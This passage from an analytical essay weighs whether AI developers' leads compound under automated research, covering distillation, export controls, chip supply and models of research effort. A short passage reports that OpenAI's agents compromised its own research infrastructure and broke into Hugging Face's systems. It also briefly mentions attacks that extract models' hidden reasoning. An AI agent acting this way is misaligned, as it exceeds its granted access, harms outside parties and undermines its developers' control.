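Suppose the gaps between leading developers are no wider at the end of 2025 than in 2023. If leads compound under human research, this should have been unlikely, say 0.1. If leads never compound, it should have been likely, but spending or luck could still have widened the gaps, so 0.8 seems reasonable. If leads compound only under automated research, the probability should be slightly lower, say 0.7, because AI was doing a little of the research by 2025.

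Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of what happened under that hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 1. Since the starting probabilities are equal, each hypothesis's final probability is that chance divided by the total of 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.6. The last column repeats the calculation with 0.4 in place of 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of no widening | Final probability | With 0.4 instead of 0.1 |
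|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds under human research | 33% | 0.1 | 6% | 21% |
| Compounds only under automated research | 33% | 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| Never compounds | 33% | 0.8 | 50% | 42% |

All the inputs are illustrative. The 0.1 suits fast compounding, but 0.4 may be better for slow compounding, which is easier to miss. With 0.4, the first hypothesis has a probability of 21%, so it remains a real possibility.

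The odds of the second hypothesis against the third barely change in either version. They start even and end at 7 to 8. Someone who began by thinking compounding under automated research three times as likely as no compounding at all would still think it 2.6 times as likely. The record would have halved those odds only if the chance of no widening under the second hypothesis had been 0.4. That would require AI to have done a substantial part of the research by 2025, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it did not.

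### "It has not started yet"

A sceptic can object that people can always explain narrow gaps by saying that AI research isn't yet automated enough for leads to compound. If the gaps are still narrow in 2028, they can say it then, and again in 2030. If no result could count against the claim that leads will compound, it deserves little weight as a forecast.

The objection is harder to dismiss because the automation of AI research is likely to happen largely out of public view. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Dean Ball expected this automation to begin in earnest that year, almost entirely behind closed doors and not as one recognisable event. He wrote that most outsiders might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, just as a bystander might not see much difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing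 at 300.

A smaller effect would be even harder to see. In one of Ball's cautious cases, automated researchers raise the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from fourfold to 4.8-fold. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that increase would add just over one ECI point a year.

Advocates of the timing reply can answer the objection by naming a threshold in advance. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when Sam Altman set a target of having an AI research intern by September 2026. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the target, and the target included no prediction about its lead over rivals.

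The 15% figure is a better candidate because it comes from a model of how feedback works, and an experiment could test it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. The researchers would have to fix the method beforehand, including the growth rates they assume for efficiency and research effort. Otherwise, anyone who disliked the result could move the threshold to 7% or 32%.

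However, the 15% figure concerns acceleration at a single developer. Under the earlier starting values for growth and spillover, a small lead keeps growing only if the feedback strength, ε, exceeds 2.26. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, this corresponds to a gain of about 35% per ECI point. A leader could therefore pass 15% without pulling away from its rivals, and that wouldn't refute the idea that leads compound when feedback is stronger.

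A testable version of the timing reply would therefore include a figure for feedback strength and a prediction of how much a lead over followers with similar resources should grow by a given date. That date can't be too soon, because if feedback is just above the threshold for compounding, a small lead might take two or three years to double. One year without clear growth would be evidence mainly against strong compounding. People who think leads never compound should also say in advance what growth in a lead would change their minds. Otherwise, they could attribute any growth to chips or money.

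### Whether 2026 is a first test

The year 2026 was arguably the first real test of whether using AI to do AI research makes leads compound. That year, Claude began to lead a noticeable share of Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its staff. If leads do compound this way, the leading developers might have begun to pull away then.

But research takes time to show up in public scores. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February, and the models released that spring came mostly from earlier work. The effect of August's 26% share would appear mainly in later models. Several American companies were also automating their research at the same time. If two rivals get the same help from AI, the gap between them is weak evidence of how much a lead in AI research helps.

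The leaders also held back some of their work. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power it used for experiments with its new Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

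More restrictions followed on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by another 59% in the next week. The amount for its other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so OpenAI had moved most of the work to other models instead of stopping it.

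The effect on OpenAI's lead could still be larger than the small fall in computing suggests. If a company's lead grows because it uses its best model for research, restricting that model weakens the feedback that a test would need to measure. The effect is hard to estimate because some experiments on other models may have been nearly as useful.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Later that month, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also urged a slower pace but disagreed about how to achieve it. If the leaders slow down and their rivals don't, the gaps could narrow even if leads would otherwise compound.

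Chip rules changed in the same months, and tighter limits on Chinese developers would have the opposite effect, widening the gap even if leads don't compound. The two influences may not cancel out, and nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it. Some trackers showed a larger American lead in November, but a change in either direction over this period would be poor evidence about whether leads compound.

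Anthropic plans to keep publishing its index and suggests that other developers publish similar measurements. If they did, researchers could check whether, in later years, companies that automated more of their research gained on rivals with similar computing power. An outside evaluator would need to rate every company on the same scale, because work rated "leads" at one company might be rated only "collaborates" at another.

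## Why followers kept up, and whether they still could

The fourth premise of the argument from convergence is that whatever let followers catch up will keep working. This is most plausible for the American companies, which can buy similar chips and hire from one another. Chinese developers are a harder case, because they have stayed roughly half a year behind the leaders with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

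Epoch AI points out that a channel can close a gap only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders. If a new training method halves everyone's costs, a company with ten times the chips still has a tenfold advantage.

### Published methods and open weights

When a company publishes a method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Sometimes just learning that something works is enough, because rivals then know which line of research to fund. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public. Several other developers also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first.

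Open weights save a follower even more work, since it can start from a finished model. But leaders can download the same weights and read the same papers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that American companies would soon adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods they had not already found.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A follower that learns a method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out much for themselves.

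Automated research might make methods harder to copy. AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models were large, distinct advances, and a rival could learn the main idea behind each from a paper or a conversation. Amodei says most of the improvements his industry finds are much smaller, often making training about 1.2 times as efficient. Thirteen improvements of that size together make training more than ten times as efficient, but nobody could explain them all in a passing conversation. If one company's AI systems found hundreds of these, outsiders might learn very little about them. But a follower with its own automated researchers might find many of the same improvements.

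### People who change employers

Researchers who move to a rival take what they know with them. Such moves probably helped the American companies keep up with one another, but nobody has measured by how much. Whether they helped Chinese companies is less clear. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

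China has many good AI researchers who were not hired away from American companies. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

If AI systems made most of the discoveries, each employee who left might reveal less to a rival, because fewer employees would understand them. The few who did would be worth more to rivals, so companies might poach fewer people and pay them more. But a thief who stole a model's weights would get the finished model without needing anyone who knew how it was made.

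### Money, chips and the cost of repeating a result

Google, Meta and xAI could afford roughly what OpenAI could, which largely explains why they caught up. DeepSeek was less of an exception than it seemed in early 2025. Reports said it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. He was arguing for tighter export controls at the time and said he couldn't confirm the reported number.

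The imbalance between the United States and China is larger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad (cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). The Chinese companies also don't have much money to close the gap. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

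A follower that can wait doesn't need the leader's chips, because better methods make a known result cheaper to repeat. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and argued that DeepSeek-V3, which had seemed astonishingly cheap, was therefore roughly on trend. By his estimate, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost three to four times less to train. He added another factor of two because DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

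However, the falling need for computing power can't fully explain why China is so close behind. If the computing power needed to repeat a result falls by a factor of four each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait 20 months to repeat the leader's result. If its own computing power also tripled each year, the wait would be 11 months, or 13 if it started with a sixteenth of the leader's. IFP worked from how capability has risen with computing power and also concluded that the American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice the measured lag.

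Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to repeat a result falls can differ widely, depending on which savings are attributed to better methods. Epoch AI's rough figures suggest that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. If the compute needed fell fourfold a year, it would still be about 60% of the original amount after four months. The figure for o1 is speculative, and OpenAI may have wasted a lot of compute on its first attempt. But a follower can also save compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, and attributing the whole saving to better methods would then overestimate how fast methods improve.

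Automated research could make it even cheaper to repeat a leader's results, but only for companies that know the new methods. If the leader keeps those methods secret, a follower's costs fall no faster than its own research allows.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But distilled models can still score well below the model they learned from. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

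Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also became more valuable as training shifted toward reinforcement learning, because a follower can train on a leader's successful answers without generating the many attempts that fail. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

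OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026) described the most detailed accusation, in which Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions.

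In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million more suspicious exchanges and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot AI has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Both claims could be true, since a company can collect a rival's outputs and still make most of its progress through its own ideas.

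Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, and the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The number of exchanges also measures how much a company tried to collect, not how much its models improved. Nathan Lambert looked at what the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used Claude for and called the real impact "very mixed" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects.

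Lambert doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 entirely through more post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. This involved more reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking. Interconnects argues that a company can't copy those environments, or the systems for running them, from a chatbot's answers. But it can buy them, and American data companies sell them to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk adds that the newest environments cost far less after a few months, so a follower saves money by waiting.

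IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that Chinese companies would otherwise trail. If a lead in months is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage in computing, halving the lead from a sixteenfold advantage is equivalent to reducing the computing needed by a factor of four. Epoch AI also thinks that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Both estimates rely on the same experiments, in which small models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

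Hindustan Times reported that in July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling models from outside the company and acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is one executive's account, and the public knows it through a Chinese news site's paraphrase. Still, such an admission is probably more reliable than an accusation against a competitor.

Zhang also said that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to overtake the leader this way. If he is right, distillation can explain why the gap between American and Chinese models stayed narrow, but not why companies have overtaken one another.

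If AI automates research, distillation would still work for any improvement that appears in the answers a company sells, but it would do less for improvements in how the company does research. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese companies have suggested self-improving AI may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) worries instead that Chinese companies are locking in distilled gains just as AI is about to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

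### A rival's model as a research assistant

In January 2025 Amodei described how a lead in AI could become durable. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If export controls kept China from getting them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he saw "at least the possibility" that this temporary lead would last.

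He also wrote that it was unclear whether such a lead would last. In the same essay, he said he thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and cheap, and he expected this to change quickly as spending rose. But well over a year later, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were all still making good ones.

In 2026 Amodei valued the lead for a different reason. He wanted democracies to keep it as large as possible so that they could slow down. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. She says nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer.

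Parker Whitfill replies to Amodei that the leader may end up paying for the follower's research. In his example, a follower uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The follower here uses GPT-8 to write code and plan experiments, rather than training on its answers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists this kind of help separately from distillation among the things that Chinese developers get from the United States.

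The example makes catching up look easier than it would be. Customers could not learn from GPT-8 which unpublished methods OpenAI used to build it or which experiments had failed. The follower would also need chips to run its own experiments and to train a model as large as GPT-9. It would mostly save research labour. That saving would be large if AI systems did most of the research, but on its own it wouldn't put a company with a tenth of the chips in the lead.

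The leader could also respond by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling a weaker one, or by selling models that are excellent at a few tasks but poor at AI research. It could also limit each customer's usage, which would hinder a rival running thousands of automated researchers much more than an ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic already hide their models' full reasoning and tend to use new models internally for months before releasing them.

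Limits on use are hard to enforce. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market in which "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves some of its work visible. When a developer uses Claude for programming, many of the steps run on the developer's own computer, where each edit and test can be seen. A rival can run the code and train on the examples that work.

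One company restricting access to its models would also achieve little if others did not. As data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot AI began distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to a Reuters source cited in The Business Times. A follower that wanted to use an AI model as a research assistant could switch suppliers in the same way.

### What withholding would cost

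Blocking distillers seems fairly cheap. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and it might give up about 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic doesn't expect the measures to work indefinitely, but while they work, it can keep selling its best models to everyone else.

Withholding the best model would probably cost far more. If an American company kept each new model to itself for six months longer than it does now, its customers could buy a newer model from an American rival, or use a much cheaper Chinese open-weight model that was about as good as the old one. The company would lose revenue that it could have spent on chips, so the delay might weaken its own research as well as reduce spillover. Interconnects notes that delays of some months have been economically acceptable so far because demand for American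 models has been strong. That might change if rivals released equally good models first.

A company can withhold a model at little cost for about as long as it stays ahead of the next-best company selling models. Among the American companies, that lead has usually lasted weeks or a few months. Withholding would cost least for a company that was already far ahead, so it is better for keeping a large lead than for enlarging a small one.

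A rule that made every American company delay its releases would avoid some of this problem, because none of them could take customers from the others by releasing early. ChinaTalk argues that such a delay might not even help China catch up, because if American companies all held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from.

### When the research staff runs on chips

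A company with fewer chips can partly compensate with good researchers. That becomes harder if the researchers are programs, because how many it has then depends on its number of chips. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expected each leading developer's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers as A × K / c, where A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the computing power available to run them, and c is the computing power one of them needed at the start. A leader with ten times the chips can run ten times as many researchers, or 15 times as many if its algorithms are also 1.5 times as efficient.

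How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. More thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments if the elasticity is above 1, and can't at all if it is 0.

Suppose a follower matches the leader in the number and quality of its human researchers but has only a tenth of the chips. Suppose also that computing makes up two-thirds of the leader's research costs, and that both companies' AI researchers are equally efficient. The table shows the follower's total research effort as a share of the leader's, first with humans doing the research and then with AI systems doing nearly all of it.

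| Elasticity of substitution | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

If thinking can easily replace experiments, automation reduces the follower's research effort relative to the leader's by about two-thirds, because the follower's human talent no longer makes up for its lack of chips. If thinking can't replace experiments, automation leaves the follower's relative effort unchanged, because the chip shortage was already holding it back just as much before automation.

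Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with the other. Their model doesn't allow an elasticity below 0, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because the two versions count experiments differently. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing labour with computing. The second version counts experiments close in size to a company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages as the models grew, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

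Whitfill and Wu's roughest figures are those for research computing. They took one reported ratio of research to training spending, OpenAI's for 2024, and applied it to all four companies in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The evidence on whether chips would limit automated research is therefore inconclusive.

Under the second version, a shortage of chips also looks less damaging than it does in the last row of the table. A follower that trains models a tenth as large as the leader's can run just as many experiments near its own largest size. Its methods might then improve as fast as the leader's, although its models would still be smaller.

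Another argument is that automated research would make companies more alike. Current training software is far from the best possible, and automated researchers would keep improving it. If every company ran similar automated researchers on similar chips and data, the companies would approach the same limits and end up with models of about the same quality. A company that got near those limits first would have little left to discover while the others caught up.

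Automated research might plausibly end this way, but one company could be far ahead for years before anyone came near the limits. The argument also depends on companies having similar chips, so it applies better to Google and OpenAI than to an American and a Chinese company. And a company with many more users would have data that its rivals lacked.

### The restrictions of late 2026

Two of the channels narrowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation after August, when they learned of a way to recover their models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said testers' success rate in extracting this reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk. On 19 November, an American rule took effect that requires many foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold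 is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, The Business Times reports. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the defences against distillation were partly responsible and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI's major releases have come about six months apart. Another unnamed source, cited by The Business Times, said the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

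These accounts may be accurate, but GLM-5.5 could have run late anyway because of its size. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4.

The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware projects would be about double Mozilla's September estimate of about 4.4 months, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It would be only two to three months longer than Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

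Much depends on whether Chinese chips can replace the lost computing power. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. But the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

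If the gap did widen to nine months, that would be good evidence that Chinese companies had depended on American models and rented chips. It would also count against premise 4, because it would show that companies and governments can deliberately make it harder for followers to catch up. It wouldn't show how much each restriction contributed, since the two came within months of each other.

Timing may help to separate the effects of the defences against distillation from those of limits on computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences would affect some companies sooner, because those companies use distilled data to refine existing models between major releases. Limits on computing would mainly affect the long training runs behind new flagship models. Companies also differ in their exposure to each. Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, according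 to Triolo, while ByteDance had stopped distilling outside models before the new defences appeared. If models from companies that had relied on distillation fell further behind in early 2027 and ByteDance's did not, the defences would be the more likely cause.

A wider gap would be very weak evidence of increasing returns, because the chip rule and the defences would also widen it, the first by reducing the follower's inputs and the second by reducing spillover. The table uses the earlier starting values for growth and spillover. It shows what would happen to a gap that had been steady at 8 ECI points if the defences halved the spillover rate, σ, and nothing else changed. The equation is only a rough approximation for a gap that large.

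| Feedback strength (ε) | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 points | 12 points |
| 1.5 | 13 points | 22 points |

After one year, the two cases differ by about 2 points, less than some of Epoch AI's revisions to its own scores. The difference is clear only after three years, when the gap has almost stopped growing in the first case but is still growing in the second.

Even with ε at 1.5, this lead would eventually settle at a new level. But halving the spillover would lower the feedback strength at which a small lead starts to compound, from 2.26 to 1.63. The restrictions could therefore make a runaway lead more likely later, but a wider gap in 2027 would not be evidence that one had begun.
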